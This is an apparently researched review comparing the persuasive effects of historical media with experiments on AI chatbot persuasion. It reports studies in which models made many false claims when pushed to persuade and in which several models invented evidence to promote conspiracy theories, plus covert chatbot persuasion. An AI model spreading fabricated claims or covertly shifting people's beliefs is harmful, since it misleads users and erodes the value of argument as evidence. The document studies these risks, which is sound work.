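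Even vigilance that keeps people from being deceived could leave them with fewer justified beliefs. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* considers AI that argues extremely well but is not reliably truthful, and concludes that its mere prevalence would undermine beliefs that people form by listening to arguments. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. For example, if you learn that a red lamp is shining on a wall, the wall's looking red is no longer much evidence that it is red, though it may still be.

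Suppose human advocates convince a listener of 60% of the true claims they argue for and 20% of the false ones. If a claim is as likely to be true as false beforehand, then being convinced raises its probability to 60/(60 + 20), or 75%. Now suppose an AI system convinces the same listener 95% of the time, whether the claim is true or not. Being convinced then leaves the probability at 50%. A listener who understood this would have to stop trusting arguments they found compelling, including the sound ones, unless they had another way to tell which were sound.

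## What studies of print, radio, television, schooling and social media found

The parity objection assumes that earlier media changed what people believed. This is hard to show, because people choose what they read and watch. Fox News viewers tend to vote Republican, but many did so before Fox News existed. Economists address this problem with natural experiments, in which some accident, such as a hill blocking a radio signal, means that some people receive a message while otherwise similar people don't.

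### The press and the Reformation

Jared Rubin, in *Printing and Protestants* (2014), asked whether having a printing press by 1500 made a town more likely to turn Protestant. Printers preferred rich, literate towns, which might have turned Protestant anyway. Rubin therefore used each town's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had set up his press, to estimate the effect of having one. Printing spread outward from there, so nearby towns were more likely to have a press regardless of their religious leanings. He estimated that a press by 1500 made a town at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600.

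The main doubt is that towns near Mainz also differed in other ways, such as being near the Rhineland's trade routes. Rubin controls for distance from Luther's Wittenberg and other factors, but can't control for unmeasured differences. The 29 points also can't be converted into a persuasion rate (the share of a message's unconvinced audience that it persuades), because a prince or town council usually chose the religion for everyone else.

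Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold, in *New Media and Competition*, used the deaths of master printers to study the effects of competition, because these deaths changed the number of rival firms in a town for reasons unrelated to theology. They found that towns with more competition among printers produced more Protestant material and were more likely to pass laws establishing the Reformation. It is unclear who persuaded whom, since printers may have been following their customers' opinions as well as shaping them.

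### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

The Weimar government controlled political news on German radio until January 1933, when Hitler became chancellor and the Nazis took over the stations and their existing audience. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with better and worse access to radio. In the Weimar years, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where access was better. By the election of March 1933, the effect had reversed.

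German radio could reach a whole public and change its message overnight before AI companies could, but it couldn't answer a listener's question.

Once the Nazis were in power, their broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities, most strongly where anti-Semitism had historically been high. Where it had been low, the broadcasts backfired. Comparing places with stronger and weaker signals works only if signal strength was unrelated to other reasons for supporting the Nazis, and engineers did not place transmitters at random. Adena and colleagues did check their signal estimates against local radio subscriptions, so they knew that a better signal meant more listeners.

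The Rwandan radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide, in which at least 500,000 Tutsi died. Few Rwandans in the countryside could read a newspaper, so most people got their news only from the radio. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, worked out which villages the hills cut off from RTLM's signal, then counted how many people in each village were prosecuted for violence. Villages with better reception had more perpetrators. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that the station accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, made no difference.

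Many of those 51,000 people lived outside the area of good reception. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 6,000 extra militia participants directly to the broadcasts and about 16,000 to spillovers between neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest this spread happened because RTLM persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that radio reception in an area doesn't show that people there listened. The signal covered at least half the area in only 104 of 1,065 villages. Danning also found that reception didn't help predict violence in villages left out of the original calculation. That is a serious problem for the 10% figure, although a real effect of that size could be hard to detect in such a test.

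The political scientist Scott Straus, quoted in Good Authority, argues that RTLM's broadcasts "take on significance only when situated in a broader context of violence". Comparing villages can't settle this, because all of them were in the middle of the same genocide. It is also unclear how much of what RTLM did was persuasion. The station made clear that the government would not punish killers, and it sometimes told them where to find particular people. Someone who already wanted a neighbour's land could act on that information without changing any beliefs.

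### Fox News

The best-known estimates of television's influence come from the spread of Fox News, which launched in October 1996. By November 2000, about 20% of American towns with cable could get it. Availability depended a good deal on the cable company. AT&T carried the channel in 32.5% of the towns it served, while Adelphia, which had signed a later contract, carried it in 7.5%. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), compared 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where Fox News had arrived. They estimated that this amounted to about 200,000 votes nationwide, in an election decided by a few hundred votes in Florida.

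The towns that had Fox News in 2000 had not been moving right between 1988 and 1996, before the channel existed, which makes it less likely that Fox simply went to towns that were already shifting. Republicans also gained in Senate races that Fox barely covered, so the channel seems to have changed people's general outlook as well as their opinion of George W. Bush. However, an earlier draft of the same paper found no effect, which is a reason for caution.

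Estimates of Fox News's persuasion rate in a single election range from 3.4% to 28.3%, depending on who counts as a viewer and how large its effect on votes was. The lower estimate of that effect is 0.42 points. Having the channel on cable raised the share of people who remembered watching it in the past week by about 12.7 points. Dividing 0.42 by 12.7, with a small correction for people who already voted Republican, gives a persuasion rate of 3.4%. If a viewer is instead someone whose diary shows at least half an hour's continuous viewing in a week, the same votes come from far fewer people, and the rate rises to 11.6%. The higher estimate of the effect gives 8.3% and 28.3% under the two definitions.

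The Washington Post experiment has the same problem. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give it a persuasion rate of 20%, but DellaVigna and Kaplan, who counted non-voters, got 10.9%. Persuasion rates are useful for telling a weak influence from a strong one, but not for ranking two media whose rates are 8% and 12%.

Some of those new Republican votes came from people who would otherwise have stayed at home. *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, by the same researchers, separates these voters from Democrats who switched sides. Its baseline estimate is that Fox News persuaded 4 to 8% of its audience.

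In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Martin and Yurukoglu used another accident, the channel number each cable company gives Fox News. Channels with low numbers get more viewers, and Fox's number has little to do with local politics. Among people who watched an extra 2.5 minutes a week because of the channel's number, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 points. These are casual viewers, and the effect on devoted ones may be quite different.

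They then built a model of how people choose channels and how their views change as a result. It implies that without Fox News the Republican share would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than 6 points lower in 2008. The effect grew because the channel gained viewers and moved further right. The second figure is very large for this field and depends heavily on the model. Martin and Yurukoglu also found that Fox News would have drawn more viewers if it had been closer to the centre. If so, a media owner can keep pushing a slant that loses it part of its audience, as Fox News did before Elon Musk.

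### A month of CNN

In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), the study's roughly 800 participants reported watching 14 hours of Fox News a week, and 92% were Republicans. The researchers offered to pay more than 300 of them to switch.

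CNN had an effect even on this audience, which was about as unsympathetic as it could find. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that the people who switched were 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. If half of the comparison group already supported voting by mail, the 7-point difference would be a persuasion rate of 14%. The people who switched also became more aware of bias in Fox News, though they still identified as Republicans.

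CNN and Fox News had been reporting different facts. CNN spent far more time on how severe the pandemic was, while Fox News kept suggesting that Joe Biden wanted to defund the police. The channels created a gap between their viewers' beliefs by regularly leaving things out, without needing clever arguments. A chatbot's default slant could work the same way.

Most of the viewers went back to Fox News when the payments ended, and many of the effects seem to have faded, although Kalla calls the later data inconclusive. The researchers hadn't told anyone to give up Fox News during the month, and Truth or Fiction notes that participants could record it and watch it later. The experiment therefore measures the effect of watching CNN in addition to Fox News, among people who agreed to do so for pay.

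### Textbooks in China

Schools teach pupils for years and can test them on what they are taught. Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new politics textbooks, province by province, with the stated aim of giving students "a correct worldview". One textbook author wrote that the books would "influence an entire generation of young people". Each province gave the new books first to students entering high school, so students who entered a year apart could study entirely different books.

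For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, some of them several years after they had first used their textbooks. Students who had used the new textbooks trusted government officials more, thought China was more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The shifts were mostly 10 to 20% of a standard deviation. The median persuasion rate across all the questions was 8%, and the rate was above 20% for more than a quarter of them.

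Other parts of the reform failed. The government wanted students to care more about the environment, but if anything they cared slightly less. The new books had no clear effect on national identity or political activity, although students who had used them were less likely to buy shares and bonds.

The failures are some evidence that students weren't simply giving the official answers, since they would presumably have done so about the environment too. It is harder to rule out that the choice of students distorted the size of the effect. Students at China's top university are unusually good at absorbing textbooks, which would make the effect look too large, but they also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which would make it look too small. When the researchers took a paper version to the dormitories for students who had ignored the online survey, the results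 on trust in government held up, but those on political behaviour and the wisdom of the masses were quite different.

### Most campaigns change very little

Political campaigns achieve surprisingly little compared with Fox News and Chinese textbooks. Kalla and Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), added nine experiments of their own to the 40 that Simon and Altay cite. In both sets, the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Campaigns did persuade people when they made contact long before election day, but the effect wore off. They also had some success when an opponent held unusually unpopular views and the campaign worked hard to find voters who might care.

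Advertisements do slightly better. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, showing 49 advertisements to about 34,000 people. An advertisement moved people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved their intended vote by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. If support were evenly divided, that would be a persuasion rate of about 1.4%. The effect hardly varied with who paid for the advertisement, whether it attacked or praised, or which party the viewer supported. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared this result with the effect of a chatbot that argued covertly, and found the chatbot's effect about as small.

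It is much easier to get people to vote at all. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate that canvassers and callers turned between 4 and 26% of the non-voters they reached into voters. Most people already think they ought to vote, so they only need a reminder.

These results don't contradict those for Fox News. A campaign has people's attention for a few seconds, they know the campaigners want something from them, and an opposing campaign usually reaches them too. By contrast, viewers choose to watch a news channel every day to find out what is happening.

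### Social media feeds

The largest experiments on social media took place around the 2020 American election, when Meta let outside academics change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed, which ranks posts by what the company predicts a user will respond to, with one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, people spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the posts Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no effect on polarization.

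Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. This barely changed how polarized they were or what they thought of the candidates. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but the result did not meet the threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance.

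Sceptics can fairly cite these experiments against the social media panic of the 2010s, but the experiments all took place in the same unusual autumn, which weakens them as evidence. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in the standard feed. The comparison group was therefore using a version of Facebook with less untrustworthy news than usual.

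Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension, which didn't require the company's permission, to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users during the 2024 campaign. For ten days they moved posts expressing hostility to the other party, or support for undemocratic behaviour, up or down. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's warmth towards the other party rose by about 2 points when they saw fewer such posts and fell by about 2 points when they saw more. The change was small, but the experiment lasted only ten days and moved only one kind of post.

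In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Trump. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off.

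This may explain why the 2020 experiments found so little. Researchers took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years, so they couldn't measure how it had already affected them. A study that tried to measure a chatbot's influence by asking regular users to give it up for a month would have the same problem.

### When earlier media had large effects

The evidence that propaganda needs a monopoly to work is mixed. Rwanda fits that idea, as does Fox News, whose effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels. The Chinese curriculum fits less well, because students had the internet and the textbooks influenced those who followed foreign media about as much as those who didn't. In the Reformation, competition among printers helped a new message spread. A monopoly mainly protects its owner's preferred message, and it may not be enough even for that. Danning cites research that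 found no link between access to West German television and protests in East Germany, where the government was losing its monopoly to foreign broadcasts.

Long exposure has better support. Students who used a textbook for three years still showed some of its influence at university, whereas the effects of watching CNN for a month mostly wore off. But the hundreds of advertisements that Simon and Altay mention also ran for months and had minimal effect, so repetition isn't enough on its own. The audience also seems to need to treat the source as a place to learn things.

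Some evidence suggests that the young are easier to influence, but the effect of age is hard to separate from other causes. Cantoni and colleagues think their students' youth might be one reason why textbooks compare so well with television, but the students also spent far more hours with the message and had to pass examinations on it. Nobody has taught the same course to middle-aged people for comparison. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), did find that decades after the Nazi period, Germans who grew up under the regime were still much more likely to be committed anti-Semites than those born earlier or later. The difference was greatest in districts that had voted for anti-Semitic parties before the First World War.

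That last detail suggests that a message's effect depends partly on whether the audience already sympathizes with it, as was also true of Nazi radio. Prior sympathy seems to matter most when a message asks people to hate or harm somebody. It matters less for plain facts, since Republicans learned things from CNN. When most of the audience already agrees, few people are left to convince, which may be why Fox News had a smaller effect in Republican districts.

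The most useful result for the parity objection is that large effects never required anything like AI. RTLM, Fox News and the Chinese politics textbook sent the same words to everyone. RTLM ran call-in shows, as Danning notes, but none of the three could respond individually to everyone in its audience. If a study finds that a chatbot shifts opinions by a tenth of a standard deviation, or persuades 8% of the people it reaches, a sceptic can reply that a schoolbook has done as much. The many failures also support the sceptic, at least against the fear that a campaign could swing an election by buying a persuasive chatbot.

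But the sceptic's choice of precedent matters. Campaigns and advertisements interrupt people, whereas people choose to use a chatbot or watch a news channel, and expect to learn something from it. The historical record is therefore less reassuring about a chatbot that leans one way in its everyday answers. But people also choose to use Facebook, and the 2020 experiments there found almost no effect on their politics.

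None of these studies can show whether a chatbot's ability to reply affects its influence on belief. They also relied on uneven access, which arose when hills blocked a signal, a cable company was late to carry a channel, or a province waited another year for its books. Chatbots became available to almost everyone with an internet connection at about the same time, so there are few similar comparisons between people with and without access. Italy's data protection authority created one in 2023, when ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks, but anyone with a virtual private network could get round the block.

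## Experiments that compare AI with human persuaders and fixed messages

Researchers can use experiments to create comparison groups, which are rarely available in historical evidence about chatbots. They randomly assign paid volunteers to talk with a persuasive AI, a human persuader or a chatbot that sticks to a neutral topic, then compare the volunteers' opinions. Some researchers also give one group a fixed message instead of a conversation, to test whether persuaders are more effective when they can reply.

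### Champion debaters against AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with the best human persuaders they could recruit, using 18,978 text conversations. Most of the team work at Oxford or at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In the first three of their four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, and the effects below are differences from that group.

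The researchers recruited skilled human persuaders and gave some of them extra advantages. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people who do paid online studies, and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Nineteen canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, where they had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

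| Persuader | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use AI's average over three experiments. No individual did better than AI either. The most persuasive person in the first two experiments, a coached debater, scored 4 points below it. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Some opponents would have changed their answers after a neutral chat too, so these percentages don't measure persuasion alone.

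Older comparisons found a much smaller difference between AI and human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies and found that AI and people were about equally persuasive on average, though individual results varied widely. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that most of this variation was explained by the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. The average therefore combines systems with little in common, most of which are now out of date, but the results are still a useful reason not to treat persuasiveness as a fixed property of AI.

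### AI at human speed

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to narrow the gap between human and AI persuaders, first by coaching the humans. Forty-three debaters returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could have been due to chance.

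The researchers also made the AI's replies shorter and slower. Debaters had averaged 54 words a message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had averaged 294 words and taken less than a second. When the models aimed for about 51 words and each reply arrived after about 92 seconds, the AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

Of all the experiments on AI persuasion, this one bears most directly on whether AI differs from earlier persuaders in degree or in kind. If AI had an ability that people lack, such as guessing from a few sentences which argument would work on a listener, that ability should still have shown up in 51-word messages. The experiment didn't detect one, though it could have missed a small effect. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasiveness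 very well across all the groups, among humans as well as AI systems. By this test, AI's advantage in text is a difference of degree, because AI does more of what good debaters already do.

The difference in speed is still large. A debater cannot learn to write 294 relevant words in under a second, and nobody who deploys a persuasive chatbot will slow it down to make it fair to human persuaders. Even the slowed AI was about twice as persuasive as an ordinary person.

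When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI had kept 14% of its effect, compared with 5% for the human persuaders. This is some evidence against the idea that AI's speed does something new by overwhelming people with claims before they can think of objections, because opinions formed that way should fade faster than ones people have thought through.

The throughput explanation has weak points. The slowed version changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, to stop people from using AI-written text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Campaign volunteers who text voters, by contrast, can paste in prepared paragraphs. If the number of facts explains AI's lead, a debater with a good file of such paragraphs might close much of the gap.

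### A pound for Save the Children

The fourth experiment used money because moving a slider on a questionnaire costs participants nothing. Participants talked with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

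Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. AI also got more people to give something. Behaviour was worth testing separately from attitudes because earlier research had found that AI's effects on the two can be uncorrelated.

The sums were small, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, and participants had only just been given the pound. Giving away an extra 15 pence of it is very different from agreeing to a monthly payment from one's own bank account or changing one's vote. The canvassers were typing, so they couldn't use eye contact or tone of voice as they might on a doorstep. When the researchers gave participants another pound about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what participants did with it.

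The result shows that AI's advantage isn't limited to survey answers, but we still don't know how far it extends to decisions that matter a great deal to people.

### Conversation against a fixed message

Newspapers and advertisements can't reply, so the most important comparison for older media is between a conversation and a fixed text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Some participants only read a 200-word message written by a model, while others talked with the same model. The conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. The effect was roughly 10 points for conversations and roughly 7 for messages.

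The ability to reply may have made the AI more persuasive, but some of the gain may have come from the amount of text, given the effect of slowing the AI. The average conversation lasted seven turns, so it probably contained far more text than the message did. A fairer test would give readers a fixed text as long as the whole conversation, although fewer of them might finish it.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for real candidates. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points. PsyPost reports that about a third of the initial shift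 remained weeks later.

These effects were larger than those typically found for video advertisements, which barely change anyone's vote. Lin and colleagues took the advertising figures from earlier studies. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and also found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive. Kalla's involvement is notable because he had co-written the research showing that campaign contact usually has no effect in general elections.

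An advertisement takes perhaps thirty seconds, though, and people can look away from it. These chatbots had several minutes of a paid participant's attention.

### Many facts, some of them false

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out people's own experiences and listens without judging. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

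That last figure is a correlation, and models that make many claims may be more persuasive for other reasons. The experiments on voters provide a firmer test. When Lin and colleagues stopped their chatbots from using facts and evidence, persuasion fell by more than half, according to PsyPost.

Stafford considers this good news, because it means that people respond to reasons and aren't being manipulated with tricks. But the facts were not reliably true. Overall, 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments were rated accurate, but the share fell when models were pushed hardest to persuade. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other strategies and 62% of the time when told to use information. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When researchers told a model to fabricate information in one test, it became less accurate but no more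 persuasive.

In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People do seem to respond to reasons, but they have little chance of checking 37 of them in 15 minutes. A fast-talking expert creates the same problem for an audience, which is one reason formal debates have time limits and an opponent.

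The 2025 study also tested Burtell and Woodside's prediction that an AI could draft many replies and send the one most likely to persuade. A second model, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, scored at least a dozen drafts at each turn. This raised the effect of a small Llama model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. The same method added only about 0.6 points to the large companies' own models. The technique therefore mostly helps weaker systems catch up, which makes it less plausible that a few owners could keep persuasive AI to themselves.

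### Personal details

Personalisation added little to AI persuasion in the 2025 experiments, although many warnings assume that AI will persuade people by tailoring arguments to their age, politics and personality. The experiments gave models the participants' initial views in their instructions, trained them on data that included such personal information, or used a scoring model that took it into account when choosing replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added as much as 1 point. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 messages tailored to as many as nine personal attributes did no better than a good generic message.

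Some evidence points the other way. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) arranged short debates with 900 people. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it knew basic facts about the person it was debating, and about as persuasive when it didn't. But the study was far smaller than Hackenburg and colleagues', and personalization effects of that size haven't appeared in the larger studies.

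*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation in a study of advice rather than persuasion. On five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. Some chatbots had the participant's answers to a long questionnaire, some had a record of earlier conversations, and some had neither. After the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous. The chatbots with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on that day, so the difference may have come from their instructions to personalise. The gap narrowed later. Personalisation made no detectable difference on most other measures, including closeness to the chatbot, which grew over the five days with every version.

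Even the chatbots without personal data could respond to what the participant had just written, so these experiments tested what a profile adds to a conversation already tailored to that person, not whether responsiveness matters. A canvasser at the door also learns more from the first thing a voter says than from the voter's age. The evidence weakens the idea that AI has unprecedented power because companies hold so much data on their users, but nobody has tested what a chatbot could do with years of someone's private conversations.

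### Believing it is a machine

People may respond differently when they think they are talking to an AI, whatever it writes. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people had described AI as having either no real opinions or fixed ones, so participants presumably saw little point in trying to change its mind.

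In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and Alonso recruited 955 participants who each believed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported claim, and had a language model argue against it with facts and evidence. Participants' confidence in their beliefs fell whether the researchers had described the model as an AI tool or as a human expert, with no significant difference between the two.

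These findings may be compatible. People who think they are facing another participant may think they can win the argument, but few expect to out-argue an expert, so the expert label could have discouraged argument as much as the AI label did. The topics also differed, since the question of when to exercise can't be settled by facts, but there is plenty of evidence about the moon landings. An experiment with 955 people split into several groups could also miss a modest effect.

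Other work on labels supports Tomaino's finding but isn't conclusive. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research in which attributing a message to AI made people more receptive to opposing views. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people who thought their opponent was an AI agreed with it more, but the research institute FBK points out that the causation could be reversed, because people who have just lost an argument may prefer to think their opponent was a machine.

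If Tomaino is right, people treat a chatbot partly as they treat a newspaper, because they don't expect to change what either one says by arguing with it. A chatbot could then reply as a person does while meeting little more resistance than print. That combination has no obvious precedent, but it depends on people believing that AI can't be persuaded, and they may stop believing this if they use chatbots that change their answers easily.

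Participants in the 2026 experiments rated the slowed AI as more human-like than the fast one, which complicates the throughput result. They may have argued with it more for that reason, so its shorter messages may be only part of why it lost its advantage. But persuasion is closely linked to the number of claims, so the human-like impression is unlikely to explain the whole loss.

Warnings seem to work better than labels. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) pools all of one team's experiments with such warnings and finds that they cut AI's persuasive effect by 48%, without significantly reducing people's overall trust in generative AI. A short piece of advice can therefore strengthen people's resistance to AI persuasion, at least in a conversation right afterwards.

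### True and false conclusions

The sceptic might hope that good arguments win in the end because true claims have more evidence behind them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. Nearly all of the theories were false.

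A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o produced similar results and argued for the theories just as readily. People also rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them.

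Truth did have some advantages. The case against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while the case for it moved 7% that far. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. In a later experiment, people also wrote mock social media posts. The case against a theory made them much more willing to post against it, while the case for it made them only slightly more willing to promote it.

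Costello and colleagues then told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theories worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11 points, but arguing for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, often because it began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when the model did promote the theory, belief rose less than before, and most of that rise came from true statements arranged to suggest a false conclusion.

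Some companies' models show a similar restraint without being told to. In the last experiment, the researchers explicitly allowed four newer models to invent evidence. When instructed to argue for conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was meant to convince. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually followed the instruction, and 41% to 89% of their claims for the theories were false.

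Human propagandists can also make lies as convincing as the truth, so this ability isn't special to AI. But it makes more concrete the philosophical worry that compelling arguments would stop being good evidence if AI could convince people equally well of true and false claims. GPT-4o came close to doing this, as measured by average belief among people who hadn't made up their minds.

The effect of the accuracy instruction has a weaker precedent, because an editor who orders reporters to stick to the facts can't count on all of them to obey. But an operator who wants to mislead people can leave the instruction out, so the public depends on the people who write the instructions and train the models.

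Most persuasion experiments record only whether people moved toward the position the AI argued for. The AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review of randomized trials cited by Velez and colleagues, covers how generative AI affects the accuracy of beliefs. Accuracy is often the more useful measure. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, shifts of about 12 points left people better or worse informed depending on the direction.

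### What payment buys

Because these experiments assign participants at random, they are good evidence that the conversations caused the changes in belief. They are also the best way to find out which features of AI change beliefs, since researchers can remove one feature and measure whether the effect shrinks. Participants may sometimes have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, but that would hardly explain effects that were still detectable months later.

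The main limitation of these experiments is that they can't show how many people would have such a conversation unpaid. Participants in the 2025 experiments could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, but they continued for seven on average, so they didn't find it a chore. However, they had come to take a survey. In the field, covert AI persuasion over eight weeks had little effect.

The experiments also didn't expose participants to opposing arguments. In an election, someone who hears a chatbot's case for one candidate will usually hear the other side too, and Costello and colleagues' corrections show how completely a reply can undo a persuasive conversation. If both campaigns have equally good chatbots, their effects may largely cancel out, as those of opposing advertisements do. If only one side has them, or if a company's models will argue for only one side, the experimental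 results become more relevant.

Strangers typing to each other also don't represent all of human persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts building relationships, capturing attention and changing what people think is normal as forms of persuasion, and uses Bill Clinton's in-person political conversations as an example of human persuasion at its best. The debaters and canvassers in these experiments were skilled, but their audience had never met them and couldn't see or hear them. A priest or an old friend might do much better against AI than a world champion debater.

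The effect of a single conversation may also be a poor guide to the effect of repeated ones. Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Daily use might renew the effect before it faded, as daily viewing may do for Fox News, or people might get used to the arguments and stop paying attention. Finally, the AI in these experiments was instructed to change people's minds, whereas most people ask chatbots for something else.

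## Influence from default answers, writing suggestions and flattery

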